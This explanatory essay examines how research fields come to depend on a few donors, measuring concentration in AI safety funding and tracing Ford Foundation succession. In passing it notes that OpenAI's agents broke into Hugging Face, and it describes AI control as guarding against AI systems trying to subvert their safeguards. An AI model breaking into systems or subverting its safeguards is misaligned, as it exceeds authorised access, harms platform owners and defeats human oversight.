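# Research fields that depend on a few donors: succession, mission drift and the exposure of AI safety

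## How a few donors come to carry a research field

Some research fields live mainly on grants from a few foundations or rich individuals. A field here means the researchers, organisations and advocates working on one problem, and its grantees are those who live wholly or partly on grants. Population control grew on such funding in the decades after the Second World War. Nuclear arms control has relied heavily on it, and so has biosecurity, the effort to protect people from the natural, accidental or deliberate spread of dangerous pathogens. AI safety, the effort to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing large-scale harm, relies on it now. Donors die, hand over to their children, lose money or change their minds. An exit is a donor's decision to stop funding a field, and a dominant donor is one whose exit no other existing donor could make up for.

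Charity as a whole depends less on a few donors. In the United States, individuals gave $394.2 billion of the $617.20 billion that went to charity in 2025, and foundations gave $117.15 billion, according to Giving USA's *charitable giving rose to $617.20 billion in 2025* (2026). A church or a food bank can draw on hundreds of small givers, so losing one hardly matters. A field comes to depend on a few donors only when companies, governments and ordinary givers all neglect its problem.

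### Why companies and governments hold back

Companies hold back because they cannot charge for the result. If researchers prevent a pandemic, everyone benefits, including people who paid nothing, whom economists call free riders. The usual remedy is taxation, since a government can make everyone pay. But a government has to decide how much to buy, and that decision leaves some people wanting more. The economist Burton Weisbrod showed why in *Toward a Theory of the Voluntary Non-Profit Sector in a Three-Sector Economy* (1972). He imagined seven voters who want different amounts of a collective good and pay the same tax for each unit. Under majority rule, the fourth voter, the one in the middle, gets the amount he wants. Voters one to three pay for more than they want, and voters five to seven would pay for more than they get.

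Those last three can move somewhere else, set up a smaller government of their own, buy a private substitute, as a shipowner buys radar instead of relying on lighthouses, or form a voluntary organisation to supply the extra themselves. When a problem is new, the middle voter usually wants the government to supply nothing, so it supplies nothing, and Weisbrod expected voluntary groups to act first. He pointed to sixteenth-century England, where private philanthropists paid for schools, hospitals, bridges, dikes and fire-fighting equipment long before the state did. He also explained why a majority might accept a tax break for donors: the middle voter gains a little from the extra supply and pays only part of its cost.

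*Revisiting the Theory of Government Failure in the Face of Heterogeneous Demands* (2019) reports that formal tests of Weisbrod's theory have given conflicting results, and the refined version it proposes failed the article's own test. Salamon and Toepler (2015), in *Government Nonprofit Cooperation*, object that explanations of this kind obscure how naturally the state and the non-profit sector work together, each making up for the other's limits. Weisbrod's account remains useful for the early life of a field, when few voters have heard of the problem, but it explains later developments less well.

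These fields have few donors partly because of the free-rider problem, which, as Weisbrod recognised, persists when donations fund a public good. It deters small givers most. Someone with $200 to spare can see that the gift will not change the risk of nuclear war, while someone with $200 million can found three research centres and see the field change within a few years. The subject is also technical and distant, with no grateful beneficiaries, so small givers mostly give to other causes.

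Cari Tuna and her husband, the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, have given away more than $5 billion through their foundation, Good Ventures. In Stanford PACS's *Philanthropy at an Inflection Point*, she argues that philanthropists can back research that may take decades to produce results because they don't have to justify their decisions to voters, as governments do, or answer to shareholders, as businesses do. Her examples are the Green Revolution in farming and the contraceptive pill, both of which grew out of work that looked like a gamble when donors funded it. On AI, she argues that there are very strong commercial incentives to speed up capabilities and no comparable incentives for safe deployment.

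### Whether private money should fill the gap

On 9 July 2026, Rob Reich, a political theorist at Stanford, and Alexander Berger, the chief executive of Coefficient Giving, argued before an audience about whether rich donors who can fill such gaps should also decide which ones to fill. Coefficient Giving is a grantmaker that was called Open Philanthropy until November 2025, and Good Ventures supplies most of its money. It also funds Asterisk, the magazine that hosted the event and published the exchange as *What should we do about all this AI money?*

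Reich argues that big philanthropy owes the public a justification because it turns private assets into public influence with the help of a tax subsidy. He has offered two since 2013, and Marginal Revolution's *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013) quotes both. The pluralism argument is that foundations reduce the government's control over what counts as a public good. The discovery argument is that they can run experiments over a longer time than companies or elected officials can. In his reply to critics that year, Boston Review's *Democratic Standards for Philanthropy*, Reich called discovery the better justification. As an example, he noted that the US Senate had just passed a bill to cut off National Science Foundation money for nearly all political science, a kind of pressure that private foundations do not face. Asked whether foundations deliver discovery,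 he answered that he did not know. By 2026 he was describing a successful donor as a petitioner, who builds up evidence for an experiment and then asks a democratic public to take it over.

Berger sees a billionaire's grant, like a $100 donation, as an attempt to act on a personal view of the good, and he thinks Reich demands too much public justification for it. He also thinks that governments and markets leave much more undone than experimentation, and that even a government that worked perfectly would neglect those who have no vote in it. The people who would benefit from a malaria vaccine do not vote in American elections and have too little money to interest drug companies. Farm animals have no vote, and neither do the future residents of housing that a city has not yet allowed.

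Reich accepts that this is what donors are doing, but not that it entitles them to tax subsidies, perpetual institutions and light accountability. The two men disagree mainly about whether private conviction is enough to justify a subsidised form of influence, and siding with either settles little about any particular field.

The two pictures imply different futures for a field, though. If Reich's applies, the state adopts the donor's experiment once it works, and the donor can leave without much harm. If Berger's applies, the people who benefit never acquire votes or purchasing power, no government is waiting to take over, and the work lasts only as long as the donors fund it. Pandemic preparedness seems to fit Reich's picture at least partly, since voters fear epidemics. It would be rash to count on a government taking over work on behalf of distant or future people.

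### How the money moves

A founder transfers shares or cash to a foundation, which invests them as an endowment. A board, at first often the founder, a spouse and a few trustees, decides how much to spend and on which subjects. Programme officers, who each look after a subject, find people worth funding and write the case for a grant. The board or the president approves it, and the money goes to a university, a charity or, less often, an individual. A field can lose its funding at any of these points, for example when a single programme officer changes jobs.

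Good Ventures has no staff. It relies on Coefficient Giving, which Tuna chairs, for research and recommendations, and she and its staff influence each other. Tuna told Stanford PACS that her heart was in global health for most of her time in philanthropy, but that the pace of AI progress and her trust in the colleagues closest to it led her to share their sense of urgency.

The legal form that holds the fortune matters too, because it settles what the donor must pay out and what the public can see. The commonest form for large fortunes in the United States is the private foundation, which typically takes its money from one person, one family or a small group. Public charities, by contrast, draw on broad public support and already run programmes, and for that reason, PKF O'Connor Davies, an accounting firm, explains, Congress imposed a minimum payout on foundations only. The rule dates from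 the Tax Reform Act of 1969, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Private Foundations*. In PolicyRisk's summary of the tax code, the yearly minimum starts from this sum, before certain adjustments:

minimum = 5% × (market value of assets the foundation does not use for its own charitable work − debt it took on to buy them)

A foundation with $2 billion in investments and no such debt must therefore distribute about $100 million. Section 4942 of the U.S. Code, *Taxes on failure to distribute income* (2015), gives it until the end of the following year to do so. If it misses that deadline, it owes a 30% tax on the undistributed amount, and a further 100% if it does not correct the shortfall within 90 days of official notice, according to the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*. It may also set money aside for up to 60 months for certain major projects and carry excess distributions forward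 for five years.

The minimum payout protects charity in general but does almost nothing for a particular field. The foundation can drop a subject and meet the minimum with grants to something else. The minimum also rises and falls with the value of the foundation's assets. If its $2 billion is in one company's shares and the price halves, the required payout falls to $50 million.

A foundation that earns 7% or 8% a year and pays out 5% can roughly keep up with modest inflation and last indefinitely. Most foundations are perpetual in this way, according to Boston Review's *Perpetual Giving Machines*. The alternative is to spend down, giving everything away by a set date or within the founder's lifetime. Reich favours spending down, partly because an old foundation has a reputation to protect and so becomes afraid of failure.

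A donor-advised fund is a lighter arrangement than a foundation. A donor puts money into an account at a charity, takes the tax deduction immediately and recommends grants later. The charity legally controls the money, while the donor keeps what the IRS calls advisory privileges. The account doesn't have to pay out anything in a given year, and outsiders cannot trace a grant to the account it came from. Reich calls these funds a scandal because the firms that hold them earn fees on money that has not been granted. Berger is less critical and puts the average payout at around 20% a year, compared with the 5% minimum for foundations.

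The average payout rate supports Berger. *The Annual DAF Report 2025* (Heist, Vance-McMullen and colleagues, 2025; figures reproduced by TaxProf Blog) counts 3.56 million accounts worth $326.45 billion in 2024, which paid out $64.89 billion that year. The report's payout rate of 25.3% is grants divided by assets at the start of the year. Dividing by year-end assets gives 20%. But Reich's reply concerns individual accounts, for which the industry publishes no figures. Some donors empty their accounts in a few years, and others leave the money there for life. Researchers in a field promised $50 million from such an account cannot tell from the average which kind of donor they have.

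Some donors give through a limited liability company that they own, as Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan chose to do in 2015. The donor gets no tax deduction until the money reaches a charity, but has no minimum payout, need not publish grants, and can invest in businesses or pay for political campaigns. The sharpest difference from a foundation is in lobbying. Foundations may not lobby, with narrow exceptions, although the charities they fund face looser limits, as the former foundation president Paul Brest notes in Boston Review's *Policy Advocates*. Advocates for a law therefore depend on a narrower set of donors than laboratory researchers do.

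### What a grant buys, and for how long

Managers can spend a general grant on whatever the organisation needs, including salaries, rent or a change of plan. A project grant pays only for named work. Suppose a think tank has $3 million in the bank and spends $200,000 a month. It appears to have fifteen months of runway, the time a grantee can operate on the money it already has. If $1.8 million of that can only be spent on a project that employs two people, the rest of the staff may have closer to six months.

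Most grants run for one to three years, after which a grantee that wants to continue must apply again. Reich objects to one-year grants that are renewed only if they produce measurable results, because they give up the long time horizon that justified philanthropy. The argument for short grants is that donors otherwise learn little. Berger complains that feedback in much of philanthropy is painfully weak, and a renewal date at least forces someone to check on the work. Short grants also let a donor leave a field quietly, by not renewing rather than by cancelling. Some donors ease the loss with a final grant, which is often larger or longer than usual.

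Over longer periods, control of a fortune or foundation passes from its founder to heirs, trustees or staff, a process called donor succession. The successors inherit both the money and the donor intent, meaning what the founder wanted the money used for, which may be written down or have to be inferred. People disagree about how tightly this intent binds successors. Reich worries about donors' control reaching across generations, while the economist Tyler Cowen, one of his critics in 2013, did not see donors keeping such control in practice.

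Mission drift is a gradual change of purpose, either in a foundation whose trustees and staff move away from the founder's aims or in a grantee that changes its work to suit what its funders will pay for. Both can happen in a field at once, as when a foundation's new trustees take up a new cause and the grantees rewrite their proposals to match.

### Why the donor gains control

Resource dependence theory explains the grantee's side of this. Its classic statement, *The External Control of Organizations* (Pfeffer and Salancik, 1978), argues that an organisation comes under the control of whoever supplies what it needs and cannot replace. The theory takes its idea of power from the sociologist Richard Emerson, who in 1962 treated power as a property of a relationship, with A's power over B equal to B's dependence on A. Jaquette, in *Resource Dependence Theory Part I, Emerson’s Theory of Power*,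 lists three things that determine dependence: how much the organisation needs the resource, how free the supplier is to withhold it, and how few alternatives there are. A professor who needs a foundation's money to do any research is very dependent on it if no one else will provide the money, and much less so if there are several possible funders. Every laboratory needs electricity, but the electricity company has little power over them because it cannot simply refuse to serve one, whereas a foundation can refuse anyone.

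Pfeffer and Salancik supported the claim with data on companies. Israeli managers would give up more return to invest in a development area created by the government if a larger share of their sales went to the government. American defence contractors that depended more on government business replied more favourably to women seeking jobs, at a time when the government was pressing for affirmative action. No official had to order either response. This part of the theory bears most on research, where a grantee may anticipate a funder's wishes without anyone voicing them.

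In *More than a Metaphor*, Wry, Cobb and Aldrich (2013) reviewed 1,772 articles that cite the theory's founding book. They found that 1,442 did not engage with it and only 88 tested its arguments. Those tests broadly supported the theory, with mixed results on company boards. Most of them dealt with mergers, alliances and directors of firms, so applying the theory to charities and universities relies partly on analogy, though a close one. Dependence can also be mutual, which gloomy accounts of philanthropy tend to leave out. A donor who wants results in a field with only four competent organisations needs those four.

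The standard remedy for dependence on a supplier is to find others. Another is to give the supplier a seat on the board, in the hope that it will then have a stake in the organisation's survival. *Resource Dependence Theory* (Davis and Cobb, 2009) describes this as trading sovereignty for support. Company executives had largely lost interest in the idea by the 1990s, since directors owe a legal duty of loyalty to the company whose board they sit on. The trade is even worse for a grantee if its donor already decides whether it survives.

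A field can depend on a steady donor for decades without trouble, but it is exposed if that funding might change. The first step in judging this exposure is to find out how much of the field's funding each donor actually provides and whether anyone could replace them. In AI safety, which Good Ventures has funded since 2015, that assessment is already contentious. The second step is to ask what could make each donor stop or change course, since a founder's death, a fall in a share price and a new strategy give different amounts of warning. Other fields, such as nuclear arms control after the MacArthur Foundation left, then give some idea of how much of the lost funding other donors replace, and how soon. It makes sense to assess a field's protections only after this, because a reserve that covers a delayed grant may be useless if a donor leaves permanently.

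## Measuring how much of a field rests on a few donors

To measure how much a field depends on a few donors, an analyst lists what each donor gave in one year and calculates each donor's share of the total. Most disagreements start with the list, because the same donor can provide most of a field's funding on one reasonable list and a small share on another.

### Making the list

Measuring donor concentration starts with deciding which grants belong to the field. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, distinguish AI as a tool that charities can use from AI as a set of social problems they can work on. A grant for finding drugs with AI uses the tool without addressing its dangers, so it falls outside AI safety. Other grants are harder to place. The OpenAI Foundation, the non-profit that owns a large stake in OpenAI, runs a programme called AI resilience.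 *AI Safety Funder Bulletin*, a digest for people seeking grants, describes the programme's subjects as biosecurity, cybersecurity, model safety and AI's effect on young people. An analyst could reasonably count all four or only model safety, so it makes sense to compute donor concentration for both a narrow boundary and a wide one.

Research inside AI companies should stay off the list. Companies pay their safety teams from their own budgets, so no foundation's exit would close those teams. Counting their payroll would make the field look well protected, even though that money would not help a charity that had lost its main grant. Company money belongs on the list when it goes to outsiders. *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees*, from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, reports more than $5 million for 11 grantees. The same rule applies to governments, so the list should include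 anything the UK AI Security Institute awards to a university but not the salaries of its own researchers.

The list should also show money paid, not money promised. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation committed $25 billion to health and to reducing the harms of AI, without a time frame, and in March 2026 it pledged to grant $1 billion over the next year. *OpenAI Foundation pledges $1 billion* (Beaty, 2026) reports that the foundation's latest tax filing at that point, for 2024, showed $7.6 million in grants. In December 2025 the foundation announced another $40.5 million, but that went to community groups for AI literacy, civic life and economic opportunity. Counting the pledges would have made the foundation the largest donor in AI safety for 2025, although the *Bulletin* reports that it gave the field nothing that year.

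A signed grant is more certain than a pledge but less certain than a payment. The largest in AI safety so far went to Resolution, a new organisation working on rigorous methods for making AI systems do what people intend. Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving* divides the sum into a base of $108 million and $52 million that depends on hiring and on how much computing power the work needs. Only the base is reasonably certain, and even that will not all arrive in one year. Where a grant has a stated term, it is fairest to spread the sum over that term, so a $68 million grant over three years counts as about $23 million a year.

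The last step is to remove double counting, which happens wherever one grantmaker funds another. Lightcone Commons, a fund announced in 2026, gets its first money from Dustin Moskovitz, the Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, an older fund for small grants and others, so listing it as a separate donor does not add a new source of money. Resolution's base also includes a small budget for grants to other researchers, which an analyst could easily count again when they receive it. An analyst can avoid this by crediting each dollar once, to the person or company it originally came from.

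Coefficient Giving advises more than 20 individual donors on AI safety, according to its *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025). They count as separate donors because they control their own money and can keep giving if Good Ventures leaves. But they rely on the same advisers, which matters when asking who decides where the money goes.

### One number for concentration

The simplest measure is the largest donor's share. It ignores everyone else, though, and a field in which one donor gives 50% and another 45% is in a different position from one where the other half comes from a hundred people. The concentration index, which economists use to study market power, takes in every donor by adding up the squares of their shares:

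H = w₁² + w₂² + … + wₙ²

Here w₁ is the first donor's share of the total as a fraction, w₂ is the second donor's, and so on. Squaring the shares gives large donors more weight. If four donors supply 70%, 15%, 10% and 5% of a field's money, then H = 0.49 + 0.0225 + 0.01 + 0.0025 = 0.525. If each gave 25%, H would be 0.25, and if one gave everything, H would be 1.

The reciprocal, 1/H, is easier to picture because it gives the effective number of donors, meaning how many donors of equal size would produce the same index. It is 4 for four equal donors but 1.9 for the four unequal donors, so by this measure the field is about as concentrated as one with two equal donors.

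### When donors' fortunes move together

Even the effective number of donors can make a field look less exposed than it is, because it treats donors as independent. Four donors who give equal amounts but all hold shares in the same company might cut their giving in the same month.

To see how much this matters, suppose every donor's giving fluctuates with the same volatility s, the standard deviation as a fraction of its usual level. Suppose also that any two donors' giving has correlation r, which is 0 when they are unrelated and 1 when they rise and fall in step. The variance of the total has one term for each donor, s² times the square of that donor's share, and these terms add up to s²H. It also has a term for every ordered pair of donors, r times s² times the product of their two shares. All the shares sum to 1, and 1 squared is still 1, so the products for pairs must sum to whatever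 the squares leave over, which is 1 − H. Hence:

variance of total giving = s²(H + r(1 − H))

With four equal, unrelated donors, the variance is 0.25s², a quarter of the variance with a single donor. If their giving is correlated at r = 0.8, the variance is (0.25 + 0.8 × 0.75)s² = 0.85s², or 85% of the single-donor figure. If a single donor's giving typically swings by 30%, the total from four unrelated donors swings by 15%, and the total from four correlated donors by nearly 28%.

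Adding donors of the same kind hardly helps, because the variance never falls below rs² even as H approaches zero. A field whose donors all became rich from one industry can therefore recruit dozens more from that industry and remain almost as exposed to a crash as before. A government, or a smaller donor whose money comes from another source, may do more for stability.

The formula assumes equal volatility across donors, which is false if one holds government bonds and another holds a start-up's shares. It also describes only fluctuations, and a donor may leave for reasons unconnected with money even when every fortune is growing.

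### Whether anyone could step in

An index for a whole field can hide differences between grantees, since some have five donors while others have one. A more direct test is to ask whether any other funder could provide most of a grantee's budget if its main funder left. If the answer is no for most of the field's important grantees, the field has a dominant donor in practice, whatever the value of the index.

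A replacement donor must have enough money, want to fund this work and be acceptable to the grantee. A policy group may find even a wealthy donor unsuitable. According to Coefficient Giving's article on new funders, a group on the American right gains from having funders who are visibly on the right, and a group that works on European policy gains from European funders.

Counting donors is a poor substitute for this test, as the funding of FAR.AI, a research non-profit, shows. FAR.AI announced commitments of more than $30 million for 2025 in *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) and named Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among its principal supporters. Coefficient Giving's grant record, which Longterm Wiki reproduces, lists a grant of $28,675,000 over three years, dated September 2025. Coefficient Giving may therefore have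 provided as much as 95% of the money.

### Who pays for AI safety research

The *Bulletin* is the most useful starting point for AI safety, since it gives yearly amounts for the main grantmakers. Many of its numbers are best guesses from public information, and its compiler warns that some money appears in two rows. The table uses the *Bulletin*'s figures for every grantmaker except Coefficient Giving, whose figures come from its own *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity*.

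| Funder | 2025 ($m) | 2026, expected ($m) | What lies behind the figures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 351 | over 1,000 | Commitments, some of them for several years |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | Mostly other people's money, which it directs; 2026 doubles the first half |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | Tallinn's money; 2026 is the middle of a planned range |
| Macroscopic Ventures | 30 | 100 | A Swiss non-profit; 2026 is its stated plan |
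| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Eric and Wendy Schmidt's foundation |
| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | 10 | no estimate | A third of the $30m raised over three years, not money paid |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 | Open platform on which many people recommend grants |
| Long-Term Future Fund | 3 | no estimate | Small grants, mostly to individuals |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Part of a $1bn plan for all its causes; $130m announced by mid-2026 |
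| Lightcone Commons and BlueDot Impact | 0 | 24 | New grantmakers, partly funded by others in the table |

The 2025 column adds up to $505 million, of which Coefficient Giving provided 70%. H is 0.51 and the effective number of donors is 2.0. The *Bulletin*'s own figure for Coefficient Giving is $400 million, taken from two of the organisation's public grant lists. With that figure, the share rises to 72% and the effective number falls to 1.8.

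The *Bulletin*'s table omits Astralis, a newer philanthropic funder; the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk and also makes grants; and the UK AI Security Institute. It also omits small givers such as the Global Catastrophic Risks Fund, which gave about $1 million in the first half of 2026, according to Founders Pledge's *Our Frontier AI Grantmaking in the First Half of 2026*. These omissions bias the index upwards. To bring Coefficient Giving below half of the 2025 total, the missing donors would have needed to give $197 million, more than all the other funders in the table combined. If a single missing donor gave $100 million, H would fall to 0.38.

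For 2026 the figures are forecasts, and they point to a less concentrated field:

| What the list includes | Largest share | H | Effective donors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025, Coefficient Giving at $351m | 70% | 0.51 | 2.0 |
| 2025, Coefficient Giving at $400m | 72% | 0.54 | 1.8 |
| 2025, with one unlisted donor of $100m | 58% | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| 2026 forecasts, all funders | 56% | 0.38 | 2.6 |
| 2026 forecasts without the OpenAI Foundation | 65% | 0.48 | 2.1 |

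Much of the improvement in 2026 depends on one newcomer whose programme reaches well beyond AI safety. Most of the rest comes from Longview's increase, a figure that assumes a very good half-year will be repeated. Meanwhile, Coefficient Giving is growing faster than the mid-2026 forecasts could allow for. It committed $352 million in August alone, slightly more than in all of 2025.

Coefficient Giving's share looks much smaller when the field is defined much more broadly. In an October 2025 article, the organisation estimated that donors had spent $9 billion to $15 billion on climate in 2023, about 20 times what philanthropy spent on AI safety and security in 2024. That implies a 2024 total of $450 million to $750 million. Coefficient Giving committed $168 million to the field that year, which would be 22% to 37% of the total. The estimate probably covers more donors and more subjects than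 the $168 million does. The same article still describes the organisation and Good Ventures as a concentrated share of AI safety philanthropy. For a group working on extreme risks, the narrower list seems the better guide, because a foundation that funds work on online privacy isn't an obvious replacement for Coefficient Giving. But anyone quoting the 70% figure should say which list it came from.

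Older funding totals are of limited use for measuring how much a field depends on one donor. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* collects several, including about $9 million for 2017 and about $40 million for 2019. The 2019 estimate, by the careers charity 80,000 Hours, relied on Coefficient Giving's grants database. A total built from one donor's records may show how a field grew, but it cannot show what share of the field's funding came from that donor.

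Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a scholar of tech culture and a critic of the field, had traced more than $1 billion to a small circle of donors by late 2025, according to Fortune (2025). The circle included Moskovitz, Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin, creator of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, and Sam Bankman-Fried, whose exchange FTX collapsed in 2022. David Sacks, then a White House adviser on AI, cited her work as evidence that public distrust of AI was manufactured. In October 2026 she put the total at $2.88 billion, about 71% of it from Coefficient Giving. That total combines past grants, transfers between organisations and projected giving, so it does not measure what the field receives in a year.

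Her percentage is more useful than her total, because double counting can inflate Coefficient Giving's part along with the rest, which distorts the percentage less. A top share of 71% means H lies between 0.50, if many tiny donors gave the rest, and 0.59, if a single donor did. That range is close to the index from the 2025 table. But both counts probably use the same public grant records, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

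For the largest grantees, the replacement test indicates greater dependence on a few donors than the index does. Resolution says Coefficient Giving is its sole initial funder, and Resolution's base of $108 million is more than any other funder in the table gave to the whole field in 2025. Resolution hopes to raise money from a mixture of sources once it can show results.

Redwood Research develops AI control, methods for keeping AI systems safe even if they try to subvert their safeguards. Its November 2025 grant is recorded as $36,566,000, according to The Next Web's *The nonprofit that investigated OpenAI’s rogue agents runs on a $36m grant*. Coefficient Giving has since recommended more than $70 million for it over two years, or at least $35 million a year. Another donor would have to give more than $17.5 million a year to become its majority funder. That is half of the $35 million the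 Survival and Flourishing Fund gave across 89 grants in 2025.

Longview, Macroscopic and the OpenAI Foundation might each have that much in 2026, though Longview would still need to persuade the donors it advises. OpenAI brought Redwood in to help investigate how its agents broke into the developer platform Hugging Face in July 2026, so Redwood could hardly present itself as independent if most of its budget came from the OpenAI Foundation, OpenAI's largest charitable owner. The field has more spare money than it did a year ago, but not all of it is suitable.

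Government is not ready to take over either. Alexander Berger of Coefficient Giving said in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) that Redwood's work would clearly not exist without philanthropy, and that the government AI institutes in the United States, Britain and elsewhere have had trouble keeping staff.

The new donors may also make the field's income less steady, even as they make it less concentrated. Good Ventures' money comes from Facebook, whereas the OpenAI Foundation's wealth is a stake in OpenAI, and much of the money promised for later years consists of AI company shares. The Next Web argues that independent scrutiny of AI increasingly depends on AI companies' valuations. By the variance formula, if H was 0.51 in 2025 and the correlation r between donors was 0.2, total giving had 61% of a single donor's variance. If H falls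 to 0.38 in 2026 but r rises to 0.7, the figure becomes 81%. Both correlations are assumptions, because most of the funders began work in 2018 or later, which leaves too few years of giving to estimate r. But technology shares often fall together, so it would be surprising if r were near zero.

### Who pays for advocacy

Advocacy needs its own list of donors. Foundations face limits on lobbying, so the people who pay for campaigns differ from those who pay for laboratories, and Coefficient Giving's share of research funding is a poor guide to who funds advocacy.

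Public First Action is the largest known organisation on the side of regulation. It is a non-profit tied to two super PACs, which are committees that may raise and spend unlimited sums on American elections. One super PAC backs Democrats and the other backs Republicans, as Axios' *Anthropic pours $20 million into AI policy fight* (2026) explains. Adding up what all three organisations raised would count any transfer between them twice.

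Public First Action had raised more than $80 million by 30 June 2026, including $20 million from Anthropic, according to Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026). Three weeks later Anthropic (2026) announced a second $20 million. Anthropic's $40 million was then at most 40% of the total, well below Coefficient Giving's share of research funding. Nobody can compute H for the other donors, because groups of this kind do not have to name them.

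Anthropic's terms bar Public First Action from using either gift to influence an election. If the company stopped giving, the group would lose money for public education and policy work, but not for elections, which it already has to fund from other sources. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that individuals supply some of the group's election money, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who gave $1 million to the Public First network.

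*AI safety money floods into political races* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that AI safety groups and individual donors had spent $48 million on races in the 2026 election cycle. The donors included researchers at OpenAI and Redwood and a cryptocurrency investor, Jacob Eliosoff, who said he wanted politicians to be able to speak without fear of a rich opponent. Guardrails Alliance, a new committee backed by tech workers, had raised $11.7 million. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported that another new committee, Tomorrow Together, had announced $4 million in spending. This looks like a broader donor base than research has, but much of it appeared within a single election cycle, and nobody knows whether it will return for the next one.

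The answer changes again if the money is grouped by source instead of purpose. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts more than $180 million from AI developers, executives and investors to political groups affiliated with the industry. The donors include Anthropic, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. That grouping makes sense for an organisation concerned with corporate influence, but it cannot show how exposed AI safety advocacy is, because it combines the field's largest known company donor with the people paying to oppose the field. The $50.7 million that Sledge reports for the primaries has the same problem, since it combines the Public First network with its rival, Leading the Future.

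Leading the Future shows how quickly a group that relies on a few donors can lose its income. It started in 2025 with more than $100 million from Andreessen Horowitz, Brockman and the investor Ron Conway. Brockman then withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI's staff revolted, and Conway's spokesman said Conway regretted giving. In the third quarter of 2026, about a year after its launch, the group reported no new donations. It survived because it still had more than $20 million.

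### How few people decide

Fewer people decide what a field does than its funding shares suggest. The *Bulletin* estimates that Coefficient Giving has about 70 staff working on AI safety, Longview has 13, Macroscopic and the Survival and Flourishing Fund have eight each, and no other funder has more than two. That is roughly 110 people for a field expected to receive well over $1.5 billion in 2026. Coefficient Giving's part of that comes to more than $14 million per staff member.

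Individual decisions involve even fewer people. To move faster, Coefficient Giving changed its rules so that a typical grant needs active approval from only one person besides the investigator who proposes it. It approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation, and Resolution's grant took six weeks. Good Ventures can still decline whole categories of work, such as some conservative policy groups, and when it does, Coefficient Giving's staff look for other donors. Under this arrangement, a few people who know the subject well can act before an opportunity passes, and Coefficient Giving says its main constraint is a shortage of staff. But a mistaken view held by two or three of them can shut a line of research out of most of the field's money. Coefficient Giving admits that it was slow to see how much advances in AI had raised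 the value of technical safety work, and says it was glad that the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund was already funding some of it.

Small funders can therefore add more to the variety of judgements about what to fund than to the budget. Manifund, for example, lets multiple people recommend grants independently. In 2025 it made 234 grants totalling $6 million, while Coefficient Giving's public lists show 226 grants for the same year.

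## What happens to a foundation when its founder dies or hands over

A donor's share of a field's funding shows how much the field would lose if that donor left, but not how likely the donor is to leave. One ordinary reason donors leave is succession, which can happen when the founder dies or years earlier. The successors may keep the foundation's name and endowment but drop its old work.

### How control passes

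A founder's charter or trust deed sets out what the money is for, sometimes very narrowly. Beryl Buck of Marin County, California, died in 1975 and left oil shares worth about $10 million for charitable purposes in the county. A takeover of the oil company raised their value to more than $250 million. Marin was one of the richest counties in the United States, and the San Francisco Foundation, which managed the money, asked a court to let it spend some of it in poorer counties nearby. The foundation met so much opposition that it gave up the trust in 1986, and the money stayed in Marin.

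Most founders of large foundations write much looser deeds, and even a tight deed gives grantees limited protection. The state's attorney general normally enforces it, and a research group that loses its grant because the trustees changed their minds usually has no right to sue.

The first trustees are usually close to the founder and know what he or she wants. Most boards then elect their own successors, so thirty years later the trustees are chosen by people the founder never met. The founder's death often speeds up this change, because the foundation receives most of the fortune just as it loses the person with the firmest views about how to spend it. With many times more to spend, the foundation needs staff and a president, who often comes from a university, a law firm or government. The president or a committee reviews what the foundation should work on, and the trustees vote on the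 result.

Priorities usually change openly at that review, and later presidents often hold their own. Julia Stasch became president of the MacArthur Foundation in 2015 and moved it towards a few large programmes, which meant closing others. But the trustees who approve a review are chosen before it, so a change in the board may give a grantee more warning than the review does.

### Ford: a family that let go

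The Ford Foundation went through most of these steps in little more than a decade. Edsel Ford, the son of the carmaker Henry Ford, chartered it in 1936 with $25,000, according to Ford and Walker's *The real story of how the Ford family and Ford Foundation ended…* Its stated purpose was very broad: "scientific, educational, and charitable purposes, all for the public welfare". The timing had more to do with tax than with any charitable cause. A new law had raised taxes on large estates but exempted shares left to charity, so a foundation let the Fords keep control of the company, as EBSCO's *Ford Foundation Is Established* explains. The first trustees were Edsel himself and two men with ties to the company.

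Edsel died in 1943 and Henry in 1947, and their bequests made the foundation the largest in the world. In 1948 Edsel's son Henry Ford II, by then its president, asked H. Rowan Gaither, a San Francisco lawyer, to lead a study of how to use the inheritance. Gaither's seven-member committee recommended an international philanthropy that would work on poverty, democratic values, peace and education. The trustees unanimously approved the plan in 1949, according to the Ford Foundation. In the 1950s the foundation took up population research and many other subjects that Edsel had never mentioned.

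The board grew after Gaither's report, and Gaither became president in 1953. In 1954 the trustees' finance committee met almost 20 times to work out how to sell Ford shares to the public without the family losing control of the company, according to Financial History (2017). Henry Ford II gave up the chairmanship in May 1956 but remained a trustee for another 20 years.

Henry Ford II resigned from the Ford Foundation's board on 11 December 1976. He wrote that he took pride in the foundation but had found it "a cause of frustration and sometimes plain irritation", as Time reported. His letter made several complaints, but the press concentrated on his claim that the foundation was "a creature of capitalism" and that many people in professional philanthropy had forgotten this, according to Inside Philanthropy's *Ford and the Fords*. The trustees were already shrinking the foundation by then.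 They had considered closing it before deciding to cut it nearly in half over four years, to $100 million a year in grants and 370 staff, Stars and Stripes (1977) reported. No member of the Ford family sat on the board again until 2019.

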